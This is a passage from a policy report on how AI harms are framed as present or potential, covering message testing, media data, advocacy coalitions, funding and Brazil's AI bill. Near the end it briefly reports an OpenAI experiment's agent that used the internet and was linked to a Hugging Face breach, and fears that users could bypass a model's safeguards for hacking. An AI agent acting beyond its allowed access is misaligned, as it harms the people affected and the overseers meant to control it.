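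Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it did worst "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

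Three messages are a weak basis for judging a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Better wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs. MaxDiff gives only relative scores, so some theme has to come last even if every message would persuade people. People who say a message would make them sign a petition may never sign one.

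Trippenbach and his co-authors work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI, so they are not neutral about the outcome. They take extinction seriously, and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Before describing the test, they argue at length that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Because they want a message that works, they have little reason to misjudge which one does, but they wrote the messages themselves, so a test by people who aren't campaigning would be useful.

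Warnings about extinction persuade so few people to act that they are unlikely to have drawn many supporters away from campaigns on present harms, which is some evidence against the distraction argument. The result is less reassuring for civil rights groups, because none of the six themes was discrimination, and the nearest, inequality, also did badly. They may struggle for public support whether or not anybody mentions extinction.

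People also did not simply prefer actual harms to potential ones. The message about jobs won when unemployment in the United States was low (4.2%, according to Trippenbach and colleagues), so many respondents must have been worried about losing work in future. People can easily picture both harm to children and the loss of a job in their own lives. In focus groups, however, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility, so even a winning theme can be a poor basis for a campaign.

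### Making a distant risk feel close

A vivid enough story might help if the trouble with remote dangers is that people cannot picture them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write such stories about themselves. Users describe their circumstances, and the system infers how an event might affect them and writes an opening. They then continue the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

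The researchers tested the system on two risks, neither involving AI. The first experiment had 1,007 participants and concerned cuts to American science funding. People who used the system wrote for about six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train them. The second experiment had 894 participants and concerned a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life.

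Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story by experts on the same issue, such as an account of a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards, Ashkinaze's team measured how close participants felt the risk was to their own lives and how strongly they supported policies to address it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

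| Effect of writing the story | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for the policy | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for the policy | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

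An effect of 0.38 means that the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the risk than about 65% of those who read one. Effects on closeness were almost the same for science funding and satellites, but effects on policy support were much larger for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is more polarising. They had also changed the questions, asking two about science funding and seven about satellites, so part of the difference may come from better measurement.

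Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading one, but it made almost no difference among the rest. Most adults have heard that AI might take jobs or end humanity, so stories about those risks may change fewer minds than a story about satellites did.

These experiments suggest that how remote a harm feels depends partly on how it is presented. Someone who writes about a cyberattack that has never happened can come to feel that it concerns them. This weakens any claim that the public responds only to harms that have already occurred.

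But feeling close to a risk is not evidence that it is probable. Ashkinaze and colleagues include the settings for a story in which gravity stops working, to show how easily others can adapt their software. A company could use the same system to make people feel close to a cure for cancer that nobody has found. If campaigners on every side used it, the public might worry most about whichever risk had the best stories.

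A similar experiment on climate change, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), had weaker results. The letters increased American parents' empathic concern but did not make them see climate change as more certain or feel more personally connected to it. The researchers concluded that there were "clear limits" to what such messages can achieve, even when they move people. Co-writing may work better than reading a letter, or six minutes of writing may affect survey answers more than behavior.

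### What people searched for and journalists reported

Unlike surveys, which take a few minutes and show what people think when a researcher asks them, search and news data show what people looked for or read on their own over months or years.

Grunewald, whose findings Swoboda and colleagues cite, made the first attempt to check the distraction argument against such data in 2023, after many leading researchers and executives publicly warned of extinction that spring. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings, and groups working on present harms continued to receive grants. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most searches about present harms or the people who campaign on them. It seemed to slightly reduce searches for copyright and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against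 biased AI. The model assumed that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. The data also end in 2023, so they cannot show any slower effects.

Trippenbach and colleagues tracked searches until September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the best-known warning appeared, and hardly changed with the Bletchley summit that November. They always stayed far below the peaks for "AI suicide", which came when the news covered the deaths of people who had confided in chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine was in the news. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are a crude measure of concern, but Raine's death seems to have drawn more interest in regulation than any expert's warning about the risk to humanity.

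Journalists also wrote more about other harms than about existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights issues. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, and existential risk in 7.24%. Environmental harm was the least common of the six categories, at 1.86%.

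These figures give little support to the claim that the media are obsessed with the end of the world. But they are averages over almost three years, so they do not show whether articles on discrimination became rarer in the months when extinction was in the headlines, as we would expect if the distraction argument were right. A passing mention also counts as much as a front-page story. Allaham and colleagues used an AI model to sort the harms, and when they checked a sample of 1,060, about 15% were in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate could move existential risk up or down by a few points, but would be unlikely to bring it level with rights.

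### The visibility gap

Most of this evidence measures opinion, usually after a single reading or writing session. None of it measures what ministers put on an agenda, what a regulator spends or which laws a parliament passes. Officials attend different meetings and read different reports from the public, so they could shift their attention to catastrophic risks even if the public worried about bias as much as ever.

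Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that warnings about the future have crowded out present harms. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the risks that dominate the most influential international initiatives. For example, they argue that the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's discussions on rules for advanced AI, put speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety ahead of discrimination, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage.

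They reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models, most published between January 2018 and July 2023, to show what these initiatives were missing. They identified 14 categories of harm to individuals, society and the living world. Bias and discrimination came up especially often. The review is useful as a catalogue, and it shows that plenty of research was available in 2023 to officials who wanted evidence of present harms.

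Domínguez Hernández and colleagues measured only one side of the gap, however. They counted what researchers wrote about, but relied on their own reading of the two initiatives and on other critics for what governments discussed. Their sample of research may also lean towards present harms. They found about a third of the papers by following the references and citations of a small set they had picked themselves, and they left out policy reports and other work outside academic publishing.

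They are also clearer about the gap than about its cause. They make the distraction argument, that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from social problems, but they also attribute the gap to "power dynamics, private interests, and geopolitical priorities". If those interests decide the agenda, governments might neglect exploited workers even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The US state reports, which hardly mentioned catastrophe, fit the second explanation better.

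*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, considers the visibility gap alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings about the future distract individuals from present harms, but that they leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. This reading is right, because the visibility gap and the experiments concern different people and so do not contradict each other.

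### What would test it

The most promising data on institutions come from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which also produced the catalogue of risks used to assess the state reports. Its researchers used an AI model to check more than 950 laws, standards and other documents for 24 types of risk. Each document receives a score from one to three for each type, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

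According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an early account of the project, the documents most often covered failures of governance, attacks on AI systems and a lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page also lists privacy and unreliable performance among the five most covered types of risk. Environmental harm and the centralisation of power are among the five least covered.

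These results support part of the visibility gap argument. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complained that governments overlook environmental damage and concentrated power, and both are near the bottom for coverage. But privacy, which they also list among documented harms, is near the top, and none of the five most covered types of risk is a catastrophe. However, the collection is strongest on American federal documents, while their complaint was about international meetings. The scores also measure how much a document discusses a risk, not whether anyone has to act on it.

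A fair test would need to follow agendas, staff and money over time, and even then the results could be misleading. Suppose a regulator has 20 staff, all working on discrimination. After a year of warnings about extinction it has 50, and the 30 newcomers work on advanced AI. Critics will point out that discrimination's share of the staff has fallen from 100% to 40%, while the regulator will point out that 20 people still work on it.

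Who is right depends on what would have happened without the warnings. If parliament would not have funded any new staff, work on discrimination has lost nothing, but if it would have funded all 30 anyway and assigned ten of them to discrimination, that work has lost ten posts because of the warnings. Budgets don't list posts that a regulator never created, so researchers would have to estimate their number, for instance by comparing similar regulators in countries that differed in how much politicians talked about extinction.

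The timing of the 2023 warnings makes their effect harder to isolate. They came within months of ChatGPT's release, when governments had several new reasons to think about AI. A regulator that moved staff to work on advanced models that summer may have been reacting to the models themselves rather than the warnings.

Unlike numbers, successive drafts and meeting minutes can show who asked for an item to move down a list and why. The EU's code of practice may be a case of institutional distraction, but it is not a clear one, because its drafters gave a legal reason for making it optional to assess the risk of discrimination. Interviews with the people involved would be more useful here than another public survey.

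To test effects closer to policy decisions, researchers could show warnings about extinction to half of a group of legislative advisers, then ask all of them to divide a fixed budget between AI bias, fraud, cyberattacks, loss of control and a programme unrelated to AI. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's participants, the advisers could not raise everything at once. If those who read the warnings gave less to bias than the others did, the distraction argument would have its first direct support among people who influence policy. If they took money only from the unrelated programme, the warnings would not have reduced funding for work on bias.

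## How civil society organisations set their priorities

A campaign group with three policy staff can work on only a few AI risks. If officials describe a harm as merely potential, that might change how the group uses its time. It might work harder to prove that the harm has happened, or focus its campaigns on present harms. It might also argue or ally with groups that worry about catastrophe, and its funders might move their money. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but much of it shows only a correlation between framings and priorities.

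### The groups that lobbied on the EU AI Act

Fenner's *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* describes a split among the civil society organisations that lobbied on the AI Act in Brussels. Traditional digital rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer groups that specialised in AI wanted the law to reduce existential risks. Fenner analysed the organisations' policy and campaign documents to find out how they tried to influence the Act and why they chose different issues. In the abstract, Fenner attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors, without ranking them.

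On Fenner's account, an organisation's priorities determine how it frames AI, rather than the reverse. An established digital rights group, for example, might have lawyers who know the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, members who joined to fight surveillance, and grants for that work. A group founded to prevent extinction would have different experts and donors. Neither is likely to reconsider its purpose because an official writes "may" instead of "does". Confirming this explanation would require interviews or internal records, because campaign documents show what a group stressed in public, not what its director and board considered and rejected.

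The timing of two joint statements suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe did not set or change rights groups' priorities, though two statements are a small sample. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement by 114 organisations, appeared a year before ChatGPT made AI catastrophe a popular subject. The signatories already wrote in the present tense that AI systems "exacerbate structural imbalances of power". By the time the EU institutions began to negotiate the Act's final text in 2023, warnings about extinction were in the news, but Amnesty International's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, another joint text, still opened with surveillance, asylum, welfare and policing.

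Most civil society organisations have no position in this dispute because they do not lobby on AI. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such organisations, surveyed its members for *AI and Civil Society*. The report's chapter on advocacy, *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, explains that only 17% of the 293 respondents, or about 50, tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such work. The true share may be even lower, since members interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

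The main obstacles for civil society organisations were a lack of money and skills, hostile governments, and secrecy about AI systems. A Ugandan organisation could not afford to attend forums on AI rules. One in Afghanistan avoided AI advocacy partly for security reasons. Others mentioned visas, travel costs and meetings held in English. Whether officials describe AI risks as "potential" or "actual" was not among the main obstacles, and a group that can't pay for a policy officer has little reason to care which word they use.

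### Proving that a harm has happened

A group that wants officials to stop calling a harm "potential" has to show them that it has happened. In *Packed with loopholes*, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, called it crucial for civil society to supply "real-life examples" as officials worked out how to apply the AI Act. According to *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic initiative, commissioned the report to help guide money to groups that can litigate, gather evidence and monitor how the law works, among other tasks.

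Secrecy makes this evidence hard to get. In the CIVICUS survey, 45% of respondents complained that organisations using AI did not reveal when or how they used it, and 38% that developers did not reveal how their systems worked. These shares are much larger than the 17% that lobbied on AI, so secrecy may be keeping some groups from working on AI at all. A Nigerian respondent wrote that the country lacked experts who could check facial recognition for bias, so campaigners could not "credibly challenge powerful deployers". In Argentina, several organisations filed freedom of information requests about a government unit that uses AI for security, and got no answer.

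Campaigners sometimes cannot establish whether a system uses AI. Disha Verma, an Indian researcher, complained in a CIVICUS interview that the government calls everything AI, including what turns out to be thermal imaging. *Civil Society's Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe*, a research report, found that holding anyone accountable for AI errors is very hard, though it describes some successes. A harm can remain "potential" in official documents because the office that could confirm it has not released the records.

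The description of AI risks as "potential" may not be the reason groups spend time on documentation. Human rights groups documented abuses long before AI, because courts, journalists and donors all want evidence. In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines collected data on victims from field hospitals. Nobody doubted that mines injured people, but the campaigners had to overcome the belief that the weapon was legitimate and useful. Rights groups would probably be collecting cases of wrongful arrest today even if every ministry admitted that such arrests occur. Nobody appears to have measured how much extra work groups do because officials call harms potential.

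Documenting harms well does not guarantee a government response. On 1 December 2026, the day after Prime Minister Burnham warned that people might lose control of AI, ten British organisations sent him Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They cited a report by Parliament's human rights committee, which had found that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination". They also gave examples from welfare, housing and asylum decisions. The government's reply to the committee, due on 14 November, had still not appeared.

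The signatories feared that the silence reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". A reply 17 days late is weak evidence for that. But once a parliamentary committee has described the discrimination as fact, the government can hardly say it is waiting for someone to document it. The signatories lacked influence over ministers, and more case studies may not give them any.

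### Campaigns that begin with present harm

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of the people who wrote it replied three days later. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known campaign statement that sets present harms against future ones. It says that the harms of AI "are real and present" and accuses the letter's supporters of concentrating on "hypothetical risks".

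Besides objecting to the timing of the harms, they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software seem responsible for what it does, when the people and companies that build and use it are responsible. The harms they listed were worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

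Part of the statement was unfair. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", but they supported its proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which was on their own list of harms. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. A reader who saw only the angriest sentences would have missed how much the two sides could have pursued together.

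The pause letter's warning about the future prompted the advocates' statement, which was a direct reply. The letter influenced when they spoke and which contrast they drew. But they had set out their priorities in a paper two years earlier, and there is no sign that the letter changed what they worked on.

Several rights groups, including Liberty in Britain, drew a similar contrast after the agent incidents of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, argued that because companies that profit from AI emphasise its inevitability, its power to transform society and even its "world-ending potential", "we risk losing sight of the real influence AI has today". It therefore objected to promises as well as warnings. It also pointed out that companies selling surveillance systems to schools had no independent evidence that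 the systems protect pupils.

The branch's local examples were concrete, but not all of them showed harm from AI. A township had spent almost $60,000 meant for dealing with opioid addiction on number-plate cameras. That may be a bad use of the money, but the branch did not identify anyone the cameras had harmed. A data centre had leaked thousands of gallons of diesel into a tributary of the Hackensack River. This is an actual harm, but any building with large fuel tanks could cause it. Like Liberty, the branch was also willing to act on some forecasts, and it reported sympathetically on a coalition that wanted to halt new data centres because of "looming irreversible harms".

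Other groups campaign on present harms without mentioning catastrophe. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) contains seven essays written for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations. It appeared in September 2026, while politicians were still reacting to the agent incidents. The essays cover jobs, disability, data centre siting, immigration enforcement, Latino rights, state law and voting, and none of their titles refers to catastrophic risk.

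Two months earlier, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) had asked a commission of House Democrats for mandatory bias tests, among other protections. It also wanted Congress to write liability for disparate impact into law, so that companies could be liable for practices that disproportionately harm one group, even unintentionally. These are long-standing civil rights demands applied to new technology, and the coalition would probably have made them regardless of what anyone said about extinction.

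Rights groups take up hypothetical harms when circumstances suit them. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, describes the campaign against fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. A small committee of specialists had been raising the issue since 2004, but established groups virtually ignored them. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 29 organisations had joined the campaign by the following May.

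The weapons were about as hypothetical in 2012 as in 2011, so the change came from the support of a leading organisation. Carpenter also asks why campaigners chose these weapons over depleted uranium munitions, which were said to be already harming the health of thousands of people. If rights groups always put actual harm first, they would have chosen the munitions. For AI, this suggests that a few prominent organisations could lead many others to focus on catastrophic risks or turn away from them, however governments describe those risks.

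### Division between researchers

People who study AI's present harms and people who study its catastrophic risks often belong to different circles. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of their disagreement to how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. If that is almost impossible, spending money to prevent it is a waste, but if it is probable, working only on bias neglects a much larger danger. One side also tends to value protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other tends to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

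Some of the grievances are also personal. Bristow and colleagues report that employers penalised some researchers for raising concerns about present harms, and that these employers were often companies that now invest in preventing catastrophes or at least claim to care about them. This would explain some of the bitterness better than the wording of any policy document. However, Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which makes these complaints harder to check.

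Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The share would have been about 50% if specialists in the two fields had chosen co-authors at random.

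That figure makes the division look wider than it is. Specialists do keep to themselves, but 51% of the authors who published repeatedly had a mixed record, and the 83.1% apparently leaves them out. It fits exactly with Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for safety specialists (73.5%) and ethics specialists (68.2%) if one counts only collaborations between specialists. The study also covers researchers, many of whom never campaign for anything, so it is only indirect evidence about advocacy groups.

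### Alliances between rights and safety groups

Campaigners have often cooperated across this divide. Bristow and colleagues list several open letters as examples, including one that called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and another that sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. In 2025, groups from both sides signed the joint letter on the EU's code of practice.

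The broadest recent example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on catastrophic risks, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which documents actual harm, also signed, less than three months after estimating how many sexualised images Grok had produced. It evidently saw no contradiction between that work and joining groups that warn about extinction.

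The agent incidents led to a more specific alliance. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed it alongside Common Cause, which campaigns on democracy, and Consumer Reports, which tests products. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI. They argued that the incidents showed that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents did little damage and do not establish risks of that scale.

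Liberty published its warning against panic on the same day, in response to some of the same events. Each organisation used the events to support a case it was already making, so the events did not force any particular framing on campaigners.

The Senate letter also shows where the alliance was weak. None of the large civil rights organisations, such as the national ACLU or the Leadership Conference, signed it, and the signatories did not mention discrimination. The civil rights groups may have refused, or nobody may have asked them. In Britain, none of the ten organisations behind the December letter to Burnham was a safety campaign. Separate letters let a government satisfy one set of demands and ignore the other, though they do not prove that the groups are hostile to each other.

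American groups have united most easily against federal preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announces a letter from more than 250 organisations against adding a ban on state AI regulation to a defence spending bill. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes a similar letter against a later bill. The Leadership Conference also asked House Democrats to exclude preemption, and the signatories of ARI's letter wanted states to stay free to go beyond federal rules.

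Groups can make this demand without agreeing on which harms are worse. A broad federal ban on state AI laws could remove both California's law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, and its law on automated dismissals, so supporters of each have a reason to defend the states' powers. Common Cause signed the declaration, ARI's letter and the 2026 letter against preemption, which suggests that groups with a broad remit can connect the two sides.

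The alliance is also getting involved in elections. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. A few years earlier, many progressive campaigners regarded AI safety as a preoccupation of technology billionaires. The incidents may have changed their minds, as may voters' growing worries about AI, but it is unclear from the letter which mattered more.

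### Who pays for advocacy

Critics most expect framing to affect funding. Oldenburg and Papyshev draw on the idea that shared visions of a technology's future shape "institutional agendas, funding priorities, and regulatory pathways". If that is right, warnings about extinction should draw grants away from work on bias or surveillance. Bristow and colleagues report this complaint from researchers who study present harms, and note that some people on the other side deny any imbalance.

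The available figures are not enough to settle the dispute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Future of Life Institute received €3,531,696 from Elon Musk's foundation in 2021, which made the foundation its largest listed donor. On the digital rights side, the European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* states that the fund and another philanthropic initiative, Civitates, together support over 80 organisations working on technology in Europe. The number of organisations supported cannot be compared with the amount one group received, and there appears to be no published comparison of how much donors give in total to each kind of advocacy.

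Such a total would also be hard to calculate. Common Cause works on voting rights and has signed a letter about existential risk, so anyone calculating the total would have to decide which side a general grant to it supports. Funding for an audit that tests a model for both bias and hacking ability would raise the same problem.

Musk's grant shows that money can come before a framing becomes popular. His foundation made the grant about two years before the pause letter, so the publicity of 2023 cannot have caused it. The grant probably helped the institute (FLI) publicise its views. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have slowed the company. A donor's possible motive is a reason to examine a campaign's claims closely, but it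 does not make them false.

Technology companies can benefit from warnings about extinction even when they do not fund them. Besides the hype and investment that Swoboda's team examined, Bristow and colleagues mention easier recruitment and the chance to call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on current products. Campaigners who sincerely fear a catastrophe may therefore help the companies they want to restrain. But the industry's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that these benefits shrink once someone proposes a binding law.

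Verma, the Indian researcher, told CIVICUS that funders pay generously for work on AI safety institutes, guardrails and regulation, but cut off researchers who ask whether police forces or welfare offices need AI at all. "There is no money for that research," she said. CIVICUS adds that the problem is greatest when the money comes from the technology industry. This is one person's account, mainly about India, and CIVICUS gives no figures for the funding.

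Verma distinguishes between opposing a use of AI and improving it, not between present and future harms. A project to make a police force's facial recognition less biased deals with a present harm, but it could still appeal to the company that sells the software, because a fairer product is easier to sell, whereas a campaign to stop the police from using it would not. If Verma is right, company money does more to move advocates from opposing uses of AI to improving them than from working on bias to working on extinction risk. Comparing grants for "ethics" with grants for "safety" would miss this shift, because both kinds of work can leave the product on the market.

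Public money could make groups less dependent on companies and wealthy donors. The European AI & Society Fund recommends long-term EU grants for civil society, and wants the EU to redistribute some of the fees and fines it collects under the Digital Services Act. Groups could then hire the technical staff that many of them lack. But they would also depend on the institutions whose use of AI they are supposed to watch, and companies facing a fine could accuse them of having a financial interest in it.

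## Alternative ways of framing AI harm

Advocates who want officials to stop treating AI harm as merely potential need another way to describe it, and lawyers, campaigners and researchers have proposed at least five. These start from people's rights, a record of past incidents, the way small harms add up, society's ability to absorb a shock, or the accounts of the people most affected. Governments could combine them, but each puts duties on different people. The welfare office that wrongly stops 2,000 of 100,000 benefit payments, more than half of them in a few neighbourhoods, helps show what those duties would be.

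### Rights and remedies

Domino and Weedon (2026) object in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that most discussion treats AI risk as a property of models, which engineers can measure and reduce. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that technical vocabulary hides this choice. A company that writes about "mitigations" and "safeguards" encourages readers to ask how it can lower its own risk, rather than whom it has wronged and what it owes them.

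Their best example is the Hugging Face breach. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", but an independent investigation found that several human design decisions had contributed, even though it treated governance as outside its scope. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May, about two months before the breach. A reader who thinks the agent simply went rogue is less likely to ask what the company did with that information.

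Another of their examples is less convincing. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to a newly released model. Officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards and use it for hacking. Domino and Weedon complain that the discussion then focused on what the model could do. But officials had to answer that factual question, and the language of rights would not have helped them. It would have helped address the government's failure to give a clear process or standard of evidence, which Domino and Weedon also mention.

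ICAAD, a human rights organisation, and the law firm King & Wood Mallesons developed a framework that maps specific AI harms to ten fundamental rights. Biased hiring software comes under equality, for instance, and facial recognition under privacy. They made the mapping because they found that most lists of AI harms and most incident databases do not explicitly connect harms to violations of rights. They warn that the mapping is only a starting point, because a company must also examine the context in which it uses a system. They also report that many businesses still think human rights do not apply to their use of AI.

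Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of them from Google, also recommend that companies use established international human rights standards to develop AI responsibly. One reason for this industry support may be that the UN Guiding Principles are not legally binding.

In the welfare office, a rights framing would replace "The system has a 2% error rate" with "The office has withheld money from 2,000 people who were entitled to it." The office would have to explain each decision, hear appeals, repay the money and find out whether it had discriminated against certain neighbourhoods. Reducing the error rate to 1% would help future claimants, but the office would still have these obligations to the 2,000.

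Rights law is poorly suited to the dispersed, opaque harms that Shany described. It also gives ministers no guidance on how much to spend on preventing the last hundred errors. Legislators who want to protect rights therefore often classify AI systems by level of risk as well, as they have in Brazil.

### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies first approved a bill that put no specific obligations on AI companies. According to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, it passed quickly and without public hearings. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations, campaigned for a stronger bill with petitions, letters to legislators and its own proposals. CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* credits such pressure with persuading the Senate to hold hearings on a substitute. That substitute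 became Bill 2338, which the Senate approved unanimously on 10 December 2024.

*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the version of the bill that went to the Senate's final vote. Zanatta and Rielli wrote it for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group that helped draft the bill, so they know the bill well but are not neutral. The bill combines rights with levels of risk.

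| AI system | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Any system, whatever its risk | A right to know that one is dealing with AI, to privacy, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination, including the correction of biases |
| High-risk system | Also a right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it; the developer or user of the system must assess its impact on fundamental rights |
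| System with excessive risk | A ban, for example on social scoring by public authorities and on autonomous weapons |

A company has a duty not to discriminate even if its system is low-risk. The risk level also depends on how people use the system. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk when it unlocks a phone but high-risk when the police use it for mass surveillance.

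Software that helps decide whether people receive public benefits would count as high-risk. The welfare office or its supplier would have to assess the software's effects on rights before using it, and publish the conclusions. Each of the 2,000 people could demand a free explanation in plain language, contest the decision and ask for a human review. People in the worst-affected neighbourhoods could complain of indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage, but they would have to show that the criterion was abusive or unlawful.

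The bill might even prohibit the software, because it bans systems that use people's characteristics or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes or other infractions. But it also lists as high-risk some systems that predict violations from individual profiles, so it is unclear which systems a court would consider banned. Companies can also invoke trade secrets to limit what they explain, and a claimant who does not know why the system flagged her will find it harder to prove the system wrong.

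Besides the rights themselves, campaigners and artists won rules on copyright. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, let creators object and pay them. But the campaigners lost a good deal in the last weeks before the vote:

- After requests from the National Confederation of Industries, the senator in charge of the text removed rules on mass layoffs and workers' right to take part in impact assessments.
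- Senators removed threats to "information integrity" from the criteria for identifying new high-risk systems. CIVICUS reports that technology companies and opposition politicians had equated such references with censorship.
- Developers of generative AI no longer had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a system.

In the dispute over information integrity, campaigners framed false content as a harm to the public, while their opponents framed the rules as a harm to free speech. The opponents won. Brasil de Fato reported that André Fernandes, whose institute belongs to the coalition, said the change weakened the bill but might have a limited effect, and described it as a concession in a deal that let the text advance. The loss of the duty on generative AI may matter more. The senators kept remedies for people who had been harmed but weakened a duty to look for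 harm in advance, as California's legislators did when they cut the impact assessments from AB 1018.

Data Privacy Brasil still supported the bill. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the group regretted the setbacks for workers but thought the text balanced innovation and rights. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told CIVICUS that further losses were likely because companies can afford to keep people in the capital, Brasília, where they meet legislators privately, while most campaign groups are based in other cities.

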